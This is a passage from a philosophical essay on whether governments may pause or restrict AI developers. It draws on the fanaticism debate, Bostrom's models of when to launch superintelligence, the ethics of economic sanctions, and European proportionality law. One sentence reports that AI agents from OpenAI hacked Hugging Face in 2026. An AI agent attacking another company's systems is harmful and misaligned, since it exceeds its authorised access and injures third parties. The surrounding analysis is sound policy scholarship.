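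A more fundamental objection to the break-even formula is that the break-even chance shrinks towards zero as the benefit B grows, so a large enough benefit could justify almost any sacrifice for almost any chance of obtaining it. Philosophers call this fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines it as the view that, for any probability above zero, however small, and any certain, finite good, there is some finite payoff so large that having that probability of getting it is better than the certain good.

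In Wilkinson's main example, which he calls Dyson's Wager, someone has $2,000 to give away. One charity would certainly use it to save a person from malaria. Another does speculative research that has a very small chance of eventually allowing infinitely many blissful lives to exist. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is one in 10^100, and even if the malaria charity could save a billion people. Wilkinson finds it counterintuitive that the research is the better choice, but he defends this conclusion because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

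In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show why it is hard to avoid preferring a tiny chance of an enormous good to a certain but much smaller one. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. She accepts, and he keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and reduce her chance by another 0.1%. Each trade seems clearly worth making. After 50,000 of them, she has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability of less than one in 10^21, and she dies that night.

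Anyone who wants to avoid this result must reject one of the steps or deny that the steps together lead to it. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if it sometimes rules out accepting a slightly riskier prospect, no matter how much larger the payoff becomes. They call it reckless if it permits the whole series of trades. The third option is to say that every trade is an improvement but the last ticket is not better than the first, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than B, and B than C, then A is better than C. They find serious problems with both timid and reckless theories.

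Bradley Monton, whom Wilkinson lists among the critics of fanaticism, takes a timid approach and proposes ignoring any outcome whose probability is small enough. But Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities makes it much harder to decide rationally. One difficulty is that whether a probability is small enough to ignore depends on how the possibilities are divided. The chance that smuggled chips cause a pause to fail may be negligible at each of a thousand ports but substantial across all of them.

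Another approach sets an upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be. The value of an additional life may then depend on how much good the world already contains, including good that existed long ago. Someone deciding whether to fund a project might have to find out how happy people were in ancient Egypt, even though that seems irrelevant to the decision. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) examines arguments of this kind, and *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (Wilkinson) defends one of them against objections from Russell and another critic.

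Wilkinson also doubts that intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. He cites research in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. In another study, many people considered a medical operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. People who dismiss a pause because it has only a 2% chance of success may be making a similar mistake.

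But calling the illustrative pause a 2% chance of saving humanity is also misleading, because success would reduce the risk of extinction by only one percentage point. The chance that the pause prevents extinction is therefore 2% of 1%, or one in 5,000. This is small, but far larger than one in 10^100. People put on seatbelts for single journeys on which the chance of a fatal crash is far lower than one in 5,000. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests that someone who rejects fanaticism can explain wearing a seatbelt by considering a lifetime of journeys together, over which the chance of dying in a car crash is about one in 100. A government might likewise judge the pause as part of a decade of safety measures, but it would then have to add up the chances of backfire as well.

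The objection becomes much more serious once B includes people who might live in the distant future. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates that the galaxies near our own could support 10^23 biological humans. If extinction would prevent even one generation of that size, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth 10^21 lives. With a certain cost of 400,000 lives and no risk of backfire, the break-even chance of success falls to 4 in 10^16.

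At that scale C hardly matters. If D is as large as B, the formula effectively favors acting whenever success is more likely than backfire, by however small a margin. Patients who lost treatments and workers who lost jobs could not change the decision, however strong their objections. Officials following the formula would have to accept almost any sacrifice when p was slightly larger than q and reject even a restriction that did little harm when q was larger, although they have no hope of measuring the difference.

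A government can use expected value for ordinary risks without accepting all of this. Tarsney points out in *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) that the standard axioms of decision theory allow a person to be cautious about gambling with lives rather than maximise the expected number saved, even if each life is equally valuable. Tarsney tries to justify using expected value in ordinary cases while drawing a principled line between these and extreme gambles on tiny probabilities. The line matters for AI policy because arguments about extinction can fall on either side of it, depending on whether they count 8 billion people or 10^23.

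### The moral cost of delayed benefits

Even a successful pause would postpone the great benefits that AI might bring. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom calculates that every second of delay in settling nearby galaxies loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. He still concludes that reducing the risk of never settling them matters more than speed, at least for utilitarians who count every life that could exist. Because galaxies last for billions of years, lowering that risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, which is longer than any delay people could realistically cause.

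The argument changes on a person-affecting view, which holds that morality mainly concerns people who are alive now or will exist anyway. Extinction would kill everyone, but with a long delay, nearly everyone would die of old age before the benefits arrived. Bostrom argued in 2003 that on this view safety and speed had to be balanced.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* works out that balance for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, and he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to prevent most causes of death if it goes well. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 years with it if it doesn't kill everyone. If x is the chance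 that it does, launching it immediately increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97%.

This compares launching now with never launching. In a further model safety improves over time, and the best moment to launch comes when the remaining risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r),

where m0 is the annual death rate before superintelligence, m1 is the rate afterwards, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m0 at 2.5% and m1 at about 0.07%. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, the formula recommends launching at a risk of about 19%. From a starting risk of 20% that means waiting eight months, and from 50% it means waiting more than nine years. If safety work removes only a hundredth of the risk each year, the formula accepts a risk of 69%, because waiting achieves so little.

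More elaborate versions of the model justify somewhat more caution, for example because people may value their next ten years more than ten years in the distant future. The best delay is still usually short unless the initial risk is very high. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), an earlier and simpler analysis, found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more.

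Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Surgery differs from launching superintelligence in an important way, because a heart patient decides for herself, whereas whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone, including healthy children with most of their lives ahead of them. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests conflict, since the old and the sick may not survive a delay and so have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy, who can wait. He also leaves future generations out of his analysis, which he says does not by itself support any particular policy.

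Delaying superintelligence might lose many lives. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay corresponds to about 62 million deaths, over three-quarters of the 80 million expected lives saved by reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point. This assumes that superintelligence would stop nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived, which is generous, since new treatments take years to reach most people. But even a smaller number of deaths could offset much of the benefit of a pause.

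Most of this cost, however, should be subtracted from B rather than counted in C, because the world bears it in full only if the pause delays superintelligence. If a pause fails because foreign developers carry on, superintelligence and the cures arrive at about the same time as they would have without it. Subtracting the 62 million from B leaves a net benefit of 18 million lives. At a sure cost of 400,000 and no risk of backfire, the break-even chance rises from 0.5% to 2.2%, which is just above the chance in the example. C still includes the harm that even an ineffective pause does, such as lost jobs and the loss of domestic models that nobody else can replace.

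### Waiting for better information

Delay can also be valuable because officials may learn something. In another of Bostrom's models, developers do not know how dangerous their system is. They test it repeatedly as they make it safer, and launch it only once the results are good. This works better than any fixed launch date, provided that the people in charge would let a bad result stop them. The model also assumes that safety work progresses fastest in the first weeks and months after a sufficiently capable system exists, when researchers can study the system itself. A short pause at that point may therefore reduce the risk more than a much longer one years earlier.

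A government can sometimes gain in the same way by waiting before it orders a pause. Suppose the 2% chance of success and 3% chance of backfire in the earlier example are averages of two equally likely situations. In one, foreign governments are willing to cooperate, and the pause has a 4% chance of success and no chance of backfire. In the other, they are hostile, and the pause has no chance of success and a 6% chance of backfire. Ordering the pause now has an expected loss of 0.8 million lives. If the government can first find out which situation it is in, and pauses only if the others are willing to cooperate, it has an expected gain of 1.6 million lives. Neither figure includes the sure cost.

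Some writers think governments should not wait for certainty when the possible harm is irreversible. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that this precautionary principle already obliges states under international law to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, although nobody knows how likely extinction is. This is a strong reply to people who want proof of the danger before acting. It gives less help in choosing between restrictions, because even if AI is dangerous, it may be uncertain whether a pause would make it less so. A pause can also have effects that are hard to reverse. Bostrom worries that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban, as officials find a new reason to extend it each time it is due to end.

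Waiting is useful only if the government will learn something in time to act on it. Diplomats may be able to learn whether another country would accept inspections, and engineers can find out whether inspectors could detect a hidden training run. But if foreign governments won't decide whether to join until the first country pauses, that country could try a short pause that ends automatically unless others join. This would sacrifice less than a year-long halt and give a rival less time to take the lead.

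## Why refusing to trade differs from using force

The calculations so far treat a restriction as a harm that the government inflicts, much as an army does in war, but some restrictions seem different. A government that stops its companies from selling advanced chips to a foreign developer only withholds something the developer wanted to buy, without damaging its buildings or detaining its staff. If nobody was obliged to sell the developer those chips, the government may need only a small chance of success to justify stopping the sales.

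Philosophers have debated this difference mainly in connection with economic sanctions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Economic Sanctions*, by Elizabeth Ellis, defines these as the deliberate withdrawal of customary trade or financial relations in response to a target's political behaviour. The target may be a state, a company or a person. Sanctions laws bind the sanctioning country's own citizens by forbidding them to trade with the target, although people speak of imposing sanctions on the target.

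### Sanctions as a form of siege

Sanctions used to seem a mild alternative to war, and in 1990 peace activists were among those who urged them against Iraq. Gordon (1999), in *Economic Sanctions, Just War Doctrine, and the "Fearful Spectacle of the Civilian Dead"*, cites an estimate that 237,000 Iraqi children under five had died as a result. UNICEF's figure was 500,000. Later household surveys cast serious doubt on figures of this size, but the sanctions plainly hurt ordinary Iraqis far more than their leaders. Pierce (1996), in *Just War Principles and Economic Sanctions*, had already used the case of Haiti to argue that a small military operation may sometimes be morally preferable to sanctions.

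The principle that troubles these writers most is discrimination, which forbids soldiers to attack civilians directly. It is a rule about how to fight, separate from the six conditions for going to war. Gordon compares broad sanctions to a siege, in which the army eats first and the young, the old and the sick are the first to die. Civilian deaths in war are usually defended as side effects. If a bomb aimed at a military base also destroys a school, the raid would have succeeded just as well had the school survived. Gordon argues that broad sanctions cannot be defended this way, because they pressure leaders by damaging the economy on which civilians depend. If the economy were unharmed, people would complain that the sanctions were not tight enough.

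In another essay, *A Peaceful, Silent, Deadly Remedy* (1999), Gordon judges sanctions by three ethical frameworks and finds them unacceptable under each. They violate the principle of discrimination. They use the suffering of innocent people to persuade someone else, contrary to Kant's principle that human beings are ends in themselves. They also fail the utilitarian test of total benefit against total harm, because they do considerable human damage and are unlikely to achieve their political aims. Only the utilitarian objection depends on whether sanctions are likely to work, since sanctions certain to succeed would still use civilians as a means. A published reply, *More Ethical than Not* (1999), argues that Gordon may define success too narrowly and blames the failures of sanctions on poor design.

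Governments have since turned to targeted sanctions, such as freezing officials' bank accounts or banning arms sales. Gordon accepted that measures affecting only the leadership do not raise the same problems. But Bryan Early and Marcus Schulzke hold targeted sanctions to the standards of military force, so that only defence against an aggressor could justify them, and they doubt that many would meet all the conditions. Peksen (2019), in *Political effectiveness, negative externalities, and the ethics of economic sanctions*, adds that targeted sanctions also often fail, and that the resulting hardship and instability fall mostly on opposition groups and marginalised people. *Economic sanctions and just war theory* (2024) finds that sanctions on particular individuals and on goods used in human rights abuses satisfy proportionality and discrimination, but that there is too little evidence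 to say whether they have a reasonable prospect of success. On a strict reading of the success condition, a government without that evidence could not justify even carefully targeted sanctions.

Christie and colleagues apply the principles of war to sanctions more loosely. They allow causes that would not justify a war, such as ending apartheid or stopping a nuclear weapons programme. They require a government to consider every measure milder than sanctions, but not to try war first. They also consider deterrence as a possible aim. For example, sanctions on Russia might make a Chinese invasion of Taiwan less likely, though Christie and colleagues admit, as McInerney does about wars, that such an effect is difficult to verify.

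### Conditions designed for sanctions

Drew Christiansen and Gerard Powers proposed separate conditions for sanctions. They argued that countries impose sanctions in order to avoid war, and that carefully designed sanctions do less harm than war does. A government may therefore make daily life worse for innocent people for a time, if this helps to restore other people's more basic rights and does not endanger anyone's survival. On their account, sanctions are permissible only if:

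- they respond to a grave evil;
- they are part of a diplomatic effort to avoid war and find a just solution;
- they spare civilians grave and irreversible harm;
- the government has first tried less coercive means;
- their harm is proportionate to the good they are likely to achieve;
- a multilateral body imposes them.

Refusing to trade doesn't have to meet a separate success condition, because proportionality already accounts for the chance of success, as Hurka thinks it does for war. Requiring a multilateral body's approval would rule out any unilateral restriction on a foreign AI developer. This requirement guards against countries that present their own interests as everyone's, but it would also oblige the only country that makes a dangerous product to keep selling it until others agreed to a ban.

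Christiansen and Powers compare war to the death penalty, and sanctions to the seizure of someone's assets in a civil case. Gordon replies that the harm of losing assets depends on how much a person has left. Losing $1,000 would annoy someone with an income of $80,000 and $50,000 in stocks, but it may leave a poor family without heating for the winter. Ellis objects that sanctions that work by pressure push civilians into protesting against their own government, rather than merely making them endure hardship until matters improve. Protesting can be very dangerous if the government is repressive.

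### Arming an enemy who can buy elsewhere

Ellis (2013), in *Ethics of economic sanctions*, argues that sanctions should not be judged by the principles of war, because those principles rest on premises that often do not hold for trade. War consists of shooting, bombing and stabbing people. Everyone has a strong duty not to do these things without a very good reason, so a general presumption against war makes sense. Sanctions consist of not buying and not selling, and since there is no comparable duty to trade, a general presumption against them does not make sense.

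Ellis illustrates this with a country, A, that is arming rapidly and threatening its neighbour, B. B has been selling weapons to A and considers stopping, to make an attack less likely. But A could easily buy weapons from someone else, so stopping would almost certainly not weaken A. B therefore has no reasonable prospect of success. If sanctions must meet every condition for a just war, B is not permitted to stop, and has to go on arming a country that may be about to attack it. Ellis reasonably calls this absurd.

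Some of B's arms companies might be willing to supply A, because they care more about profit or do not believe their government's warnings, and it would be absurd if B could not legally forbid them to sell. The condition only forbids B to stop the sales *for the purpose of* changing A's behaviour, so B could still sell the weapons to a third country that offered a better price. Yet it is no less absurd to allow B to stop arming its enemy for money but not for its own safety.

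One way to save the success condition is to say that B succeeds in no longer helping A. The philosopher Noam Zohar defends embargoes on this "clean hands" ground. He argues that their purpose is to avoid being an accomplice to wrongdoing, which they achieve as soon as the sales end, even if the target buys the goods elsewhere. Ellis argues that there is even a duty to impose sanctions when the goods would contribute to human rights violations or other wrongs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several difficulties with Zohar's version. He thinks suspicion about how a buyer will use the goods is enough to make the seller an accomplice, whereas many people would require knowledge or intent. The argument might also demand an embargo on food, since armies need it. Other goods have both military and civilian uses, such as oil, which fuels tanks and heats homes.

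Avoiding complicity in A's wrongdoing does not make B's people any safer. It gives B a reason to forgo its own profits, but much less justification for imposing losses on people who would not have contributed to that wrongdoing.

Politicians sometimes defend an arms sale by saying that the buyer could have gone to another seller. After Hong Kong's police used British-made tear gas on protesters in 2014, Britain's foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, said that the police could have bought it from the United States. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument. One reply is that an additional seller may drive down the price and so let a regime buy more weapons. Another is that it is exploitative to profit by making other people more vulnerable. Christensen discusses a case from the philosopher Victor Tadros, in which a soldier is about to murder a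 villager and offers a traveller, Jim, some jelly beans to do it instead. The villager will die either way, but Jim surely may not kill him. The comparison is imperfect, because Jim would intend the villager's death, while an arms exporter may want only the money. Christensen's main reply is that a sale can also harm the victims through what it expresses, in addition to the material harm they would have suffered anyway.

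In *Weapons, Security, & Oppression*, Christensen concludes that states must not arm oppressive regimes or let their own companies do so, because a state that arms such a regime becomes complicit in its crimes.

### Boycotts and threats that are not yet imminent

Ellis finds similar problems with two other conditions. If sanctions required a legitimate authority, the individuals and companies that boycotted South African goods under apartheid would have acted wrongly, as if they had started a private war. Few people would accept this. Soldiers need a state's authority because killing without it is murder, but shoppers don't need anyone's permission to stop buying South African fruit. By the same reasoning, a chip maker wouldn't need to wait for a law before refusing to supply an AI developer it considered reckless.

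The other condition is just cause. Orthodox just war theory forbids a preventive war, one fought against an attack that is not yet imminent. If someone threatens to kill a person, she may not shoot him until the attack is about to happen, but she may refuse to sell him a gun long before then. This matters for AI because much of the harm people fear would come from models nobody has built yet. A rule designed for war might require a government to keep selling chips until the danger was imminent, by which time the developer would already have the chips it needed.

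The principles could be amended case by case, but Ellis would rather abandon them. On this view, the arguments for war principles concern killing, so any set of them that gave the right answers about sanctions would do so by luck. This goes too far, because the success condition is justified partly by the idea that nobody should have to suffer for nothing, which applies to hunger as much as to bombing. The arms-sale case shows only that a poor chance of success does not always rule out a refusal to trade, not that a government can ignore its chances when refusing will seriously hurt people.

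### When someone has a duty to sell

Ellis thinks sanctions need a moral justification. People often suggest to Ellis that they don't, because nobody has a duty to trade. A shopper who changes supermarkets, for example, owes the old one no explanation. Ellis finds an important insight in this argument, but the argument depends on owners having an absolute right to decide whom to sell to. If they had that right, a government would violate it whenever it forbade willing citizens to sell, and nearly all sanctions on private trade would be wrong. The argument can support sanctions only if the citizens consent and the state merely organises their boycott.

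The right to refuse to trade also has limits. The owner of the only water in a desert may not refuse to sell any to someone dying of thirst, and someone selling a car may not turn away a buyer because she is black. Sometimes it is also wrong for people to refuse together, even if each may refuse alone. In Ellis's example, snow has cut off a village for the winter, and one villager will not sell food to an enemy. His refusal may be permissible, but if he persuades everyone else to refuse as well, the enemy will starve.

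Countries that coordinate their sanctions are in the same position as the villagers. Closing off other suppliers makes a restriction more likely to work, but it also makes the buyer more dependent on the sellers who refuse to trade. An embargo on food or medicine can therefore become harder to justify as it becomes more effective.

In *Economic Sanctions, well-being, and the duty to trade*, Arancibia-Collao (2023) replies to Ellis and to Shmuel Nili, who holds that a society owes no special justification for refusing to trade across its borders. Arancibia-Collao argues that nobody can do without well-being, meaning what people need to survive and live a good life, and that people cannot achieve it without trade. On this view, whatever is indispensable to such a goal is morally required, so there is a duty to trade, although weightier duties can override it. The duty is strong if survival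 depends on the trade and weak if only a better life does.

The argument is weakest where it moves from trade in general to a particular sale. People need to trade to live well, but they can usually do without a particular trading partner. Arancibia-Collao replies that there is a weak duty to trade even when trade is merely the best way to promote well-being, and infers that Europe has an overridable duty to buy gas from Russia if it is much cheaper there than in the United States. A duty that weak may be little more than a reason to prefer the lower price. But if people's lives depend on a sale, the argument leads to the same conclusion as the desert well example.

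Cécile Fabre's *Economic Statecraft* (2019) starts from a presumptive right of buyers and sellers to trade with each other, including across borders. A regime can forfeit this right by using what it buys to violate human rights, and a company can forfeit it by supplying such a regime. Fabre still considers sanctions wrong if they are disproportionate or unlikely to achieve their aims, which for her include long-term deterrence. When the effects are uncertain, she would usually err against imposing sanctions, because she thinks it is worse to do harm wrongfully than to allow it.

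A review of the book questions this last step. A government that lets its companies buy a regime's oil is more than a bystander, because its own laws treat the regime as the rightful owner of the oil and the revenue helps keep the regime in power. It may contribute to harm whether it allows the trade or stops it. This weakens the presumption against sanctions where trade already exists, but only to the extent that the trade supports the wrongdoing.

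### Chips, customers and a developer's own work

Ellis's argument is strongest when the seller would contribute to the threat, as B's arms companies did. It is much weaker when the buyer depends on the goods, or when the state forces unwilling citizens to give up trade that endangers nobody. Restrictions on AI developers differ in all these respects.

A government that forbids the sale of advanced chips to a foreign developer is in much the same position as B. The developer would use the chips to train the model that the government fears. It does not need them to survive, and nobody owes it the best hardware. The chip makers lose sales, but a company has little right to equip a project that threatens other people. The government may therefore stop the sales even if the developer will probably find other chips and lose only a few weeks. But it needs good evidence of the danger. Chips, like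 oil, have many uses, so a ban on sales to an entire country would also affect hospitals and universities whose work threatens nobody. Such a ban would need a better prospect of success. So would a ban that might backfire, for example by leading the other country to build a chip industry that no foreign government could restrict.

Suppose the government instead forbids people and firms to buy the developer's services. Their payments help finance the next model, but they contribute to the danger much less directly. Fabre discusses a similar difference between selling a brutal regime weapons and selling it luxury goods, which do not help it hurt anyone but make it easier for its leaders to carry on. Most of the developer's customers use its models for harmless work and would stop only because the law required it. A clinic that relies on one of the models might be unable to replace it quickly.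 The ban also works by financial pressure, so it achieves nothing unless the developer loses money, and employees with no say in its decisions may lose their jobs. This is a mild version of Gordon's objection to broad sanctions. A slight chance that the developer will give in does not justify these losses.

The government would need less justification to stop buying the service for its own offices, as any customer may. It might also block a model because using it is dangerous, for example if it gives criminals effective help with cyberattacks. That is closer to refusing imports of beef that may carry mad cow disease, which Ellis excludes from the definition of sanctions. Such a ban succeeds if people at home are no longer exposed to the product, even if the exporter does not change its behaviour.

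The argument that there is no duty to trade does not apply to a forced pause, in which the government forbids a developer to use the chips, staff and money it already has for training. This is like taking away a gun someone already owns, rather than refusing to sell her one. It may be right to do so, because owning something does not entitle anyone to endanger other people with it, but it needs a real prospect of making them safer. B's predicament was absurd because B had to go on helping its enemy, whereas a government that declines to order a pause need not be helping the developer at all. If it has been giving the developer subsidies or access to public computers, it can withdraw them to avoid complicity without ordering the developer to stop.

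A developer that rents its computers is a harder case. If the government ordered every cloud company to end its contract with the developer, training would stop just as it would under a forced pause, although formally the government would only be prohibiting a sale. The cloud companies contribute directly to the training, so the order resembles a ban on selling chips. But the developer has built its business around those contracts, and if every supplier had to refuse at once, it could not replace them. The order would therefore need to be more likely to succeed than a ban on new chip sales, even though the developer would lose a business, while the man in the snowbound village would lose his life.

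## Why a company under law differs from a foreign state

A government that orders a developer to stop training cannot use Ellis's defence of sanctions, because it is interfering with work already under way rather than declining to sell something. This does not mean the order must meet every condition for going to war. Theologians and diplomats worked out those conditions for rulers who had no authority over one another, whereas a developer in California has been subject to American law from the start.

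### The six conditions at home

Legitimate authority is the condition that changes most when the target is a company rather than a state. It is hard to say who may authorise an attack on a state, because states have no common superior, but a company exists only because a government registered it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework in which Jayapal, a Democratic representative, would make full use of that power. The largest AI companies, those valued at $1 billion or more, could operate only with a charter from Congress, which would come up for renewal after ten years. This may be a bad way to run an industry, but companies have no sovereignty for it to violate.

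Right intention is still a concern when the target is a company. An invaded country may suspect that a humanitarian cause is a pretext for conquest, and a developer may suspect that a president who dislikes it will use safety as a pretext for shutting it down. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whose comments appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, considers emergency shutdown powers among the easiest for a president to abuse, and thinks even someone who takes safety seriously might limit them for that reason. The developer's suspicion is plausible, given that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and Washington forced the company to suspend its most advanced models in June, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. But a developer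 can turn to judges, as a country facing invasion seldom can, and although judges can't be sure of a president's motives, they can demand written reasons and evidence.

The just cause for restricting a developer is usually a risk, and orthodox just war theory does not accept most risks as grounds for war until an attack is imminent. Governments act much earlier at home, licensing nuclear power stations and testing medicines without waiting for an accident, even though the companies have usually done nothing wrong. This seems acceptable because inspecting a company kills nobody, and because nobody has a right to endanger other people unsupervised. Druzin and colleagues argue that states have a duty to regulate AI because the right to life obliges them to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them.

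Sometimes a developer has also already done something wrong. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) recounts that AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, in the summer of 2026. But the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents developers had recently disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A breach of this kind can justify penalising the developer responsible, but halting the whole industry requires evidence that something much worse is coming. A developer that has obeyed every rule should be able to resume once that danger has passed.

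The last-resort requirement is easier to meet with a domestic company than with a foreign state. A government has few options between diplomacy and war, and an enemy can arm while it tries them. A regulator can ask for test results, send inspectors, fine the company and then go to court, so a government has less excuse for skipping these steps. The United States has tried the mildest step. In September the heads of six companies signed an accord with President Trump that relied largely on voluntary measures such as safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff doubts that such promises can last, because companies that put safety first risk falling behind those that do not, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. If he is right, the government need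 not wait for the accord to fail before trying something firmer.

Proportionality is also easier to meet, because a company has no right to life. If a developer goes bankrupt, its employees can look for other work and somebody else can buy its computers. Most of the losses are in money, which a government can repay, whereas it cannot repay civilians it has killed. Repayment improves the distribution of the loss but does not reduce the total. If a pause costs users and suppliers $10 billion and the government compensates them, taxpayers bear the $10 billion instead, and C in the break-even formula is unchanged. In the earlier example, giving double weight to the losses of people who are not liable raised the break-even chance from 0.5% to 1%. Full compensation would remove most of the reason for doubling, since the taxpayers who paid would also be among the people the pause was meant to protect.

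Restrictions on a domestic developer have a better prospect of success than sanctions on a foreign government, which often fail because the government refuses to give in. A domestic developer cannot refuse for long. The FRONTIER Act, one of three major proposals on advanced AI in Congress, would back emergency orders with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which describes the July version. A single violation could therefore cost $3.65 billion over a year. That would ruin the smallest companies in the bill's top tier, which have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A much richer company might pay it if it thought it was about to build the most valuable technology in history. But wilful violations would also be crimes, and executives would have to serve any prison sentence themselves.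 If fines and prosecution failed, officials could cut off the company's electricity.

The doubt is therefore about whether rivals will also stop and whether political support for the order will last, rather than about the developer itself. A developer can influence that support in ways the target of a war cannot, such as by lobbying legislators and suing the government. Anthropic has even drafted its own bill. WLRN reports that Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, saying that strong rules would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

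### Who bears the cost

A company cannot suffer, so any harm a restriction does to it falls on people, who differ greatly in how far they are liable to bear it.

The executives who decide to train dangerous models are the clearest case of liability. AP reports that in 2025 Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, so he at least cannot claim ignorance. He might reply that the world is safer with a careful developer in the lead than a careless one. If that is true, he has reduced the danger, and the case for treating him as liable is much weaker. But he would be judging his own case, and the people at risk have no particular reason to accept his judgment.

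Shareholders profit from the risk and can lose only what they invested, while the public could lose far more. A founder with enough votes to direct the company shares responsibility for what it does, but a nurse whose pension fund holds a few shares does not, and she may not know that she owns them. Neither has a strong complaint about losing money, because anyone who invests in a company accepts the chance that the law will change. This is a weaker justification than liability, because it explains why the government need not compensate the nurse but doesn't show that she deserves to lose anything.

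Employees are harder to classify because they contribute to the threat to different degrees. A researcher who designs the training run contributes directly, much as an engineer in a weapons factory does. A cook in the company canteen contributes about as little as someone who pays taxes in a country at war. Others may work on making models safer, and a halt that put them out of work could harm both them and the public. The government could easily prevent much of this harm by requiring the developer to keep paying its staff during a pause, which would shift the loss to the shareholders.

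Most users are not liable at all. Someone who uses a model to write letters contributes a few dollars a month to the developer's revenue, and a clinic that has built its appointment system around one contributes little more. People waiting for benefits that future models might bring have contributed nothing. They are almost impossible to compensate, because nobody can identify the patients whom an undiscovered drug would have cured. Their losses, like the other harms of delay, are greatest when a pause succeeds.

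Who bears the losses can matter as much as their total. Suppose a pause costs $100 billion, with $70 billion falling on shareholders, $10 billion on staff and $20 billion on users. If a shareholder's dollar counts half, a staff member's counts in full and a user's counts double, the weighted cost is 35 + 10 + 40, or $85 billion. A ban on using the developer's models might also cost $100 billion, but with $20 billion falling on shareholders, $10 billion on staff and $70 billion on users. Its weighted cost would be 10 + 10 + 140, or $160 billion, so to be worthwhile it would need almost twice the chance of achieving the same benefit. These weights are illustrative, but any weights that favour people who are not liable would also make the ban's weighted cost higher than the pause's.

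### The proportionality test in European law

European judges regularly decide whether a government may burden people who have done nothing wrong. Their test is also called proportionality, although it is broader than the just war condition of that name. Galetta (2021) explains that German courts have used it in a structured form since a 1958 judgment about pharmacies. Bavaria had let officials refuse permission for a new pharmacy if they thought the existing ones were enough. The Federal Constitutional Court was not persuaded that more competition would endanger public health and struck down the restriction.

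*Proportionality*, by ACA-Europe, an association of Europe's highest administrative courts, sets out a three-step test. A measure must be suitable for achieving its stated objective. It must be necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure was available. The benefit of achieving the objective must also exceed the harm. The second step is close to what philosophers call necessity, and the third to what they call proportionality.

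Suitability is the part of the test closest to a reasonable prospect of success, but it is easier to satisfy. Judges generally ask whether a measure can contribute to its aim, not whether it will probably achieve it. A year-long pause that delayed the most dangerous models by a week would contribute something to public safety, so it would be suitable even if everyone agreed that a week was far too short to matter. Judges do most of their scrutiny in the later steps, where a developer might argue that compulsory testing would do as much good at less cost, or that a week's delay isn't worth a year's losses.

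A judge applying the test may ignore the chance of success. Suppose a pause has a 5% chance of working, would do 100 units of good if it worked, and would do 10 units of harm either way. It passes the suitability step because it might contribute to its aim. If the judge then weighs the 10 units of harm against the full 100 units of benefit from achieving the aim, the pause passes again. But its expected benefit is only 5 units, half the harm. The test works properly only if the judge discounts the benefit by the chance of getting it.

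One protection is that governments must bring evidence. In a case about Luxembourg's employment rules, quoted by Immigration Barrister, the EU's Court of Justice held that a state restricting the freedom to provide services must support its reasons with appropriate evidence or an analysis of the restriction's proportionality. Luxembourg could not just assert that its rules ensured good labour relations. A government defending a pause might likewise have to produce its forecast of what rivals would do. Groussot and Petursson (2024) point out that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has its own proportionality test, in Article 52(1). It allows limits on rights only if they are necessary and "genuinely meet" an objective of general interest, so a restriction that protected nobody would be hard to justify.

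How strictly judges apply proportionality depends on who made the rule. *Proportionality in EU Law* (2017) explains that the court usually overturns the EU's own acts only if they are manifestly disproportionate, but normally requires a member state to show that it chose the least restrictive means. *Principle of Proportionality*, in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law, describes a 1994 case about banana imports in which the court gave EU legislators broad discretion and asked only whether their rules were "manifestly inappropriate". Critics have complained since the 1990s that this approach neglects the balancing step and leaves individual rights poorly protected.

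An AI developer would therefore find it harder to challenge an EU-wide pause than a French one. This difference fits the problem of leakage quite well, although the court has other reasons for it. A French pause would leave developers free to continue in the twenty-six other EU countries, so it needs more scrutiny than an EU-wide one, though neither would apply in the United States or China.

### What officials would have to prove

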